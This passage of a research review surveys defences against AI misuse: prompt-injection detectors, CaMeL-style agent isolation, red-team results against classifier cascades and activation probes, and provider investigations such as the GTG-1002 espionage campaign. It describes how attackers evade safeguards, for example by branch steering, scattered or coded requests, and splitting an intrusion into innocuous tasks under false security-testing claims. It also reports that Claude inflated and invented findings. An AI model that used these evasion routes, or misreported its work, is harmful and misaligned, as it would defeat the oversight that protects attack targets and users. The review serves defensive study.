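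### Detectors and the settings they work in

Another approach is to scan incoming text for injected instructions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on one set similar to the training data and three others. It also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, without retraining it. The table below shows recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are language encoders that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

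| Test set | Word-based model | DeBERTa | RoBERTa plus rules | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 62% | 94% | 96% | 27% |
| Harmful requests among ordinary instructions | 28% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections among harmless text with suspicious wording | 54% | 60% | 44% | 0.3% |
| Conventional injections | 15% | 29% | 31% | 33% |

LLM Guard caught more of the conventional injections than any other detector, but almost none when the harmless text resembled an attack. The detectors' rankings change between test sets because each set contains different clues. A word-based model does well when attacks share distinctive phrases, but an encoder does better when the detector has to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar wording. When the researchers added flags for typical attack phrases to the word-based model, its recall on the third set fell from 54% to 5%, because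 the harmless texts contained similar phrases. A coding assistant that reads discussions of AI security would often encounter harmless text of this kind, while an agent that books restaurants rarely would.

The figures are rough guides at best. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training samples, with a standard deviation of 37 points. The tests also used datasets of prompts, and according to the study, retrieved documents and tool outputs may look quite different to a detector.

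Detectors for agents need a false-positive rate much lower than 5%, because an agent may read many passages in one task. If an agent reads 50 harmless passages and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the detectors the researchers trained caught more than 12% of the conventional injections.

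Staying within such a limit also depends on calibration. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are attacks. A provider must choose a blocking threshold before the traffic arrives. Suppose it chooses 0.95 because only 1% of harmless texts scored above that in testing, but scores drift upwards in live use and 4% do. The provider would then block 40,000 of every million harmless texts instead of 10,000. This can happen even if attacks still score higher than nearly all harmless texts, in which case a higher threshold would have worked.

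The low recall at strict limits means that some harmless texts scored higher than many of the attacks. The study suggests that poor calibration explains this, but it did not measure calibration, and its recall figures do not support that explanation. The researchers set the threshold for each recall figure on the test set itself, so only the order of the scores mattered. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, changes the scores but not their order, so it would not have changed the recall figures. Poor calibration would be an additional problem for a provider that has to fix the threshold in advance.

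Choosing that threshold takes a lot of harmless text. The study's validation set had only 41 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm meant a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. A tester needs about 300 harmless examples without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and proportionally more for stricter limits. Those examples also have to resemble the traffic the detector will face.

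### Limiting what an injection can do

A detector leaves the attacker some chance of success on every attempt. Other defences are designed on the assumption that some injections will reach the model, and they restrict what happens next.

The simplest defence is to limit the agent's tools. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need to send email or make payments, and without those tools an injection can't make it do so. But an injection can still misuse the tools the agent does need. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent with permission to send email can still leak private data in a message that looks ordinary.

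A developer can also require the user's confirmation before consequential actions such as payments or deletions. This works only if the user sees what the agent is about to do. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers hid the harmful action from the user thousands of times. A confirmation request should therefore show the action itself, including the recipient and the data, instead of the agent's description of it.

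Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, goes further by keeping trusted instructions and untrusted data apart. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its main parts. Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague, Sam:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to Sam.
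2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The privileged model never reads them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with labels that record where it came from and what the program may do with it.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It might stop if Sam has no right to see the notes.

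If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the interpreter opened the notes. If the software works as designed, this holds however many times the attacker tries. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, since the quarantined model reads whatever the notes contain. The labels matter most when a program takes something sensitive, such as a recipient's address, from untrusted text. The policy can then refuse to send private data to an address that an outsider may have supplied.

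### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL's planner has to write a program without access to the data the program will process. It therefore requires each tool's output format in advance, and it can't plan a task such as "do what this email asks", where the untrusted text determines the steps.

Estimates differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete harmless tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL maintains comparable performance on AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 harmless office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own rival design, which lets the model choose its tools step by step, completed 59. The comparison may understate CaMeL's performance, because SecureClaw's developers ran it and had to adapt CaMeL's code.

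Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a different benchmark, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners evidently lose less. CaMeL performed reasonably in these tests only after the researchers added full descriptions of what each tool returns, so differences in these descriptions may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

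These losses also exclude the effect of CaMeL's security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the checks off, CaMeL still protects against added steps but no longer checks where private data goes.

### CaMeL's successors

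Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL labels only the values that a program changes, so it misses secrets that the program can reveal by skipping a step. It also retries failed runs without tracking what each failure reveals, so an attacker could use repeated runs to extract a secret one bit at a time. Glukhov and colleagues analysed this kind of accumulation.

Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that its tracking has no such gaps, apart from what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof covers only the tracking of data, so a policy that permits too much could still let an attack through. On the banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in LLMbda succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed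 about as many harmless tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, and *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify the program before it runs.

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. One agent may correctly treat a database record as untrusted data but then include it in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as an instruction from its user. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

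The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence, which the researchers attribute more to the benchmark's fixed attacks than to immunity. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much multi-CaMeL would help the newest models against an attacker who adapts.

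Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the effect of a click depends on what the screen shows at that moment. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for every situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

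Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. For this figure, they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that count, the protected agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. With a single attempt, it solved 31, or 28%.

The user can also approve a complete plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, but approval doesn't determine which branch the agent will take. A misleading image or a fake button can cause the quarantined model to misreport what is on the screen, and the interpreter then follows a branch already in the plan, perhaps to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both checks.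 Stricter settings flagged more attacks but also interrupted more harmless tasks.

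## Red-team exercises and what they show about classifier architecture

A red-team exercise measures how much effort people need before one of them gets past a safeguard. Participants typically get access to the guarded model, a list of questions it should refuse and a chance at a cash prize. If they spend a total of 3,000 hours without a success, this shows only that a success probably takes at least 1,000 hours on average for similar people working in similar ways. That estimate doesn't apply to a group with a year to spend, its own computing cluster or several hundred accounts.

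Participants also tend to stop when the prize is no longer worth the work, whereas a state agency may keep going. But they have some advantages over real attackers, since they can usually continue after many blocked attempts and often learn which of their answers counted. The most detailed published exercises tested successive versions of one Anthropic system, so readers can compare architectures as well as attackers.

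### Classifiers trained from a written list

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and prohibited content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is prohibited. The developers turn the list into classifiers as follows:

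1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model invents new attacks on the same subjects.
4. The developers train the classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of harmless conversations.

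The permitted half of the list keeps the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data using the same process. But any gap in the list carries over to every classifier trained from it.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's input. The other read only the model's output, and after each token it estimated whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. Because the user has already seen the earlier words, a decision to stop can't be taken back. The later stages of training therefore used the highest estimate so far,

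p = max(σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(z_T))

where z is the classifier's raw score at each of the T tokens up to that point and σ squeezes it into a value between 0 and 1. If the estimates run 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the system stops the answer at the third token, whatever the fourth would have been.

### The private exercise

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They had two months to get answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic usually gives the total as "more than 3,000" hours.

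None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

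Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. The detailed results partly support him, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest. Whether such gaps matter depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps and assume an attacker who does as well as their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six questions in ten. In a simplified version of that model, a ten-step project that fails if any detailed answer is missing has a 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, chance of completion. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative. It treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and a real attacker could look for the missing answers elsewhere.

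The grading introduced errors in both directions. In many of the best reports, participants had asked a milder question or drawn out a very long answer that earned points for its length, so these reports overstate what participants extracted. But Anthropic paid for answers with half the normal detail, which gave participants little reason to push further. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the team found an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker would still have received those tokens.

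The researchers replayed a sample of the participants' attempts against different combinations of safeguards to see what each layer contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and the output classifier to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because participants had already watered down their questions to get past the classifiers.

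### A usable version and a public test

The prototype's successor used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The same method refused about 1.74% of traffic when adapted to the wider range of weapons covered in the private exercise.

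In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have ended in a clean pass. Four participants got through all eight in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

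The private exercise's failure to find a universal jailbreak is consistent with this success. At an average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would produce none about 28% of the time, even without allowing for the prototype's much stricter settings. Participants in the public test could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. Without the grader, a person with no training could learn this only by trying the instructions.

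### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic continued to attack the two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues report that it was vulnerable to scattered requests and coded answers because neither classifier processed the whole exchange.

These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

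Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then scores each new part of the answer together with everything before it. The team reused its input classifier for this, with no special training. Because a larger model now had to read the outputs, the computation required rose by half.

For these exercises Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This measure partly meets Willison's objection, since an attack no longer has to work on every question to count. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight,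 and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

Larger classifiers and more training data both improved robustness in the 2025 study, but a provider has to pay for a classifier on every message. A cascade reduces the bill by having a cheap classifier read everything and a better one read only what the first finds suspicious. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

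C = c₁ + f × c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Taking c₂ as 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so further savings had to come from making that stage more efficient.

In a cascade, the second stage checks exchanges that the first has flagged. The system refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker has to evade only one of them. If each stage independently misses 5% of attacks, the cascade misses 9.75%, whereas two classifiers that could each refuse on their own would miss 0.25%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of its own red-team examples. The first stage can use a loose threshold because the second stage checks its false alarms,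 whereas with a single classifier every false alarm becomes a refusal.

Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No attempt got the model to answer all the questions in the required detail. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in this system, which Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote took substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had therefore missed a weakness that better-equipped attackers could find.

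### What probes add

Anthropic's next version replaced the first classifier with a probe on the guarded model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in compute with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. This makes c₁ in the compute formula close to zero. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the formula gives roughly 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. That is in line with the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

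Training a probe to stop an answer midway raises a difficulty, because the training label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose that two answers share a harmless opening and one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the opening, since half of the examples that begin this way have a harmful label. Anthropic's method instead gives each token a weight in training of

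w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score at token t, the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At Anthropic's setting of τ = 1, a token that scores 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −4. The harmless opening then hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer draws a heavy penalty. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

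The probe did nearly as well as the larger classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the larger classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of examples. That agrees with Yang's finding that a layer of a different kind adds more than a second judge of the same kind. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same data they used to measure the gain, but equal weights did almost as well.

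The production system uses this combination for its final decision. When the probe passes an exchange on, the score becomes

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A probe score of 3 outweighs a classifier score of −1, giving a combined score of 1.2, so the second stage can't easily override a high score from the first. The system ran on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent 5.5% to the second stage, which cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

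| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

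The fall in cost is large and well supported. If the oldest design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as it did in the 2025 study, the newest would add less than 1%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A split that favourable would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, so reading questions and answers together probably does help, but the counts are too small to rank the three designs. Conditions also changed between exercises, as Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers,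 and if they did, the table understates the improvement.

Most of the reduction in refusals came with the rebuilding and recalibration of the old design, before the architecture changed. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the old design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

### Google's probes for Gemini

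Google DeepMind arrived at a similar arrangement in a different domain. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Their classification problem was harder than Anthropic's because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to test or repair it.

The selected probe takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, close to Anthropic's 16-token window. It was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, and with a simple probe that averages over the whole input.

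| Errors | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |
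| Weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% | 6.2% |

The weighted error in the last row counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but a probe can have a weighted error of 2.6% and still miss two-fifths of reworded attacks. Attackers can choose which kind of attack to use, so the individual rows are a better guide to exposure.

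Consulting Flash only when the probe was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The cascade's gain in accuracy is less certain than this saving, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Anthropic's system can't refuse a request without its second stage, whereas in Google's a very high probe score is enough to classify a request without Flash. This avoids running Flash on obvious attacks, but it also means that an honest security engineer's request gets no second check if it scores very high.

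Kramár and colleagues studied only probes on inputs, leaving probes on the model's answers to future work. Their probes therefore have the limitation that led Anthropic to check inputs and answers together. The researchers also trained their probes on short inputs to save money, since training an attention probe on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. The first stage of OpenAI's cascade sorts messages by topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI added activation-reading classifiers when it released GPT-5.6, so all three companies now use some form of them.

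### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long the institute's specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they have tested. For requests about biological misuse, they took ten minutes to jailbreak one model using a publicly known weakness. Another model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute attributes the increase to added layers of defence, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster repair of reported jailbreaks. It expects that a novice would need far longer.

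The institute's seven hours and the thousands of hours in Anthropic's exercises measure different things. Anthropic adds up everyone's time, including that of people who found nothing, while the institute counts only the time of a team that succeeded. Anthropic's last exercise took 1,736 hours in total, but the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours. The institute's staff are also unusually skilled and can automate much of their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the team's software sent a chatbot thousands of questions and prompts.

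Protection varies widely within a single model because a company may build a classifier for one subject and rely on refusal training for others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, attributes the gains in robustness to engineering effort, since more capable models were not noticeably harder to break and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

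The newest results concern cyberattacks. In spring 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to an account of the model's system card by Penligent, another security company. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, which companies defend most heavily, so these results don't show that safeguards have become weaker since then.

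OpenAI also automates its search for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.6* system card reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on this, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years. Hours of human effort are becoming a less useful measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, because attackers can automate their search too. The number of attempts they need may be more useful, since each attempt passes through the provider's systems and can leave a record there.

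### Design choices that set exposure

A joint classifier evaluates the question and answer together, so it can detect how they fit, and an attacker has to get past one decision instead of two that can be studied separately. It still has to be able to interpret the text, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't. A probe may help because it uses the model's own processing of the text.

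Suppose two independent layers each let through one attempt in a thousand, and an attack has to pass both. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million attempts on average. If refusals also show which layer blocked the attempt, and the attacker can work out how to pass each one separately, about two thousand may be enough. A provider should therefore give the same refusal whichever layer triggers it, and keep scores and error codes out of the reply.

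Streaming makes this harder because when a system stops an answer halfway, the user learns that the request passed the first check and roughly where the answer became suspect. Holding back the whole answer until the last check would hide this but would make everyone wait. A provider could limit the delay to recently flagged accounts. Uniform refusals also make things harder for honest users, who don't find out what to change and so need another way to request a review. None of Anthropic's exercises compared more and less informative refusals, and participants in the private one knew the system's architecture from the start, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

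Adding a probe reduces the overlap between layers, but the probe learned from the same examples as the text classifiers, so it would share any gap in the constitution. A provider can test for such gaps by having people write attacks on subjects near the edge of what the constitution covers, without using the process that produced the training data. All layers also share any weakness in the software around the classifiers, as the error with the 128 tokens showed. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the complete system as users encounter it and having people attack it regularly, because developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up with classifiers that do well only on those tests.

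Each classifier described here judges one exchange at a time, and a refusal has no effect on the next attempt, so the system ignores the evidence in a user's repeated refusals. Anthropic counted attempts only from participants whose queries the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. The 198,000 attempts on the newest system, which yielded one high-risk vulnerability, must therefore have produced at least 9,900 refusals. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic is 0.05%. Over 200 queries, an average customer would have 0.1 refusals, compared with at least ten for one of these participants.

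Reviewing such flags as a group could therefore reveal a search long before it succeeds. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week during its public test, but noted afterwards that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Some harmless users also trigger repeated flags, so a burst of flags is a better reason to investigate a user than to ban them automatically. If the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, the provider needs a monitor that groups related requests by content, such as the one Brown and colleagues built.

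The case for group review became stronger in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attempts take less effort, but the provider can still see them. At the newest Anthropic system's rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, an account has about a 0.5% chance of success if the provider bans it after an average of 1,000 attempts. An attacker would then need about 140 accounts that the provider can't link to have an even chance. Attackers who improve with practice could need far fewer, but a provider can offset some of that learning by repairing the classifier during the search, as OpenAI does when it reproduces a reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again.

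## Traffic records and providers' investigations of real campaigns

Records of real use show what attackers do outside red-team exercises, where the provider invites them and sets the time limit. Outsiders seldom see these records because providers keep their users' conversations private, so most of the published evidence on real campaigns comes from the providers' own investigators. A few public datasets supplement it.

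### How jailbreaks change

A provider that trains a jailbreak detector in spring will still be using it against the following winter's jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this time gap affects detection, using 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 universal jailbreaks dated between February and December 2023.

Only part of this dataset records real use. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation in which the researchers drew ten a day from a set of 76, taken from a website where visitors voted on them, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals. Another 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers found just 54 in the WildChat conversations, so the dataset mostly reflects which jailbreaks were popular.

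Those 54 amount to about one prompt in 365, a rare estimate of how common universal jailbreaks were in ordinary traffic. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers checked only prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a small open model. In the full dataset, about one prompt in six is a jailbreak.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues describe this as a change in the mix of prompts that arrive, while the chance that a given prompt is a jailbreak stays the same. As providers train their models to resist old jailbreaks, users move on to new ones, whose wording was not in the detector's training data.

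The researchers dealt with this through self-training:

1. People label the first month's prompts, and the researchers train a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels the next week's prompts.
3. The researchers add those prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, and train the classifier again.
4. The new classifier takes the following week, and so on.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly self-training cut this to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining on human labels.

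Self-training works because universal jailbreaks change gradually. A new jailbreak is usually similar enough to older ones for last week's classifier to recognise it, and training on it helps the classifier recognise the next variation. Attempts to save money interrupted this process. With only one week of human labels and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% without retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data where the classifier was least confident produced slightly worse results than not retraining.

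Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, which is doubtful for a coordinated campaign. Any variant the detector misses is labelled "harmless" in the next week's training data, so a campaign with many successful variants could train the detector to ignore them. Manually checking a sample of the labels would reduce this risk, but it would take people's time.

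Self-training also fails on jailbreaks that don't resemble earlier ones, so the researchers built a second system that needs no labels and ignores wording. It starts from a conversation in which the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and the system combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm. If a small test model's answers then cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the text as a universal jailbreak.

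At a false-positive rate of 1%, this monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, a lower share than the self-trained detector caught. But on two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the dataset, it caught 79% and 51% of the effective prompts, compared with 14% and 10% for the self-trained detector. Its false alarms make it more suitable for alerting analysts than for blocking users. It would miss a split-task attack, in which no single answer is harmful.

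Neither system looks for links between accounts. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early way to find such links without having analysts read every conversation. A model summarises the conversations, and the system groups similar summaries and describes each group. Analysts read the descriptions and investigate the groups that look suspicious. This can expose a set of accounts that produce the same kind of spam, even if each conversation looks unremarkable. Clio works on past conversations in bulk, whereas the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues simulated groups each request as it arrives.

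### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

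The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The software tracked the progress of each attack and combined results from many sessions, so the agents could do their parts without the wider context. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

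Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one of its examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The false claims about security testing got the campaign past Claude's refusal training and kept it going for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic also describes patterns that it treats as proof of automation and that a monitor could use as warning signs. Requests arrived at several per second for long periods, faster than a person could direct them. Claude took in large amounts of data but produced little text, because it was sorting stolen material instead of writing explanations for a reader. Work also resumed after breaks, over several days, with its earlier context intact.

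The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and used Claude to analyse the data, but it does not explain how it linked the sessions. The attackers' records probably helped. During the campaign, Claude had kept files on the services it discovered, the credentials it stole and the progress of each attack, so that one operator could take over from another. If the same stolen password appears in two sessions, an investigator can connect them even when the accounts have nothing else in common.

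Ten days is a long time when agents finish a stage of an intrusion in hours. After the campaign, Anthropic began prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous attacks and developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations. This suggests its existing monitors were not designed for this pattern.

Sceptics can point out that outsiders can check little of the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the network addresses, domains or file signatures that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders. It did not say how many accounts or sessions were involved, or give its evidence for blaming the Chinese state. In its later reporting it calls the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. The 80–90% estimate is based on the pace and volume of requests, but Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

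The operation was also less capable than that percentage implies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The report is good evidence that a real group split an attack into harmless-looking tasks and ran it through a model with safeguards, but weaker evidence about who the group was or how much less it would have achieved without Claude.

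### What had changed by August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then criminals, students and a lone activist were running automated campaigns of the same kind, some with attack software that anyone can download. One Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates.

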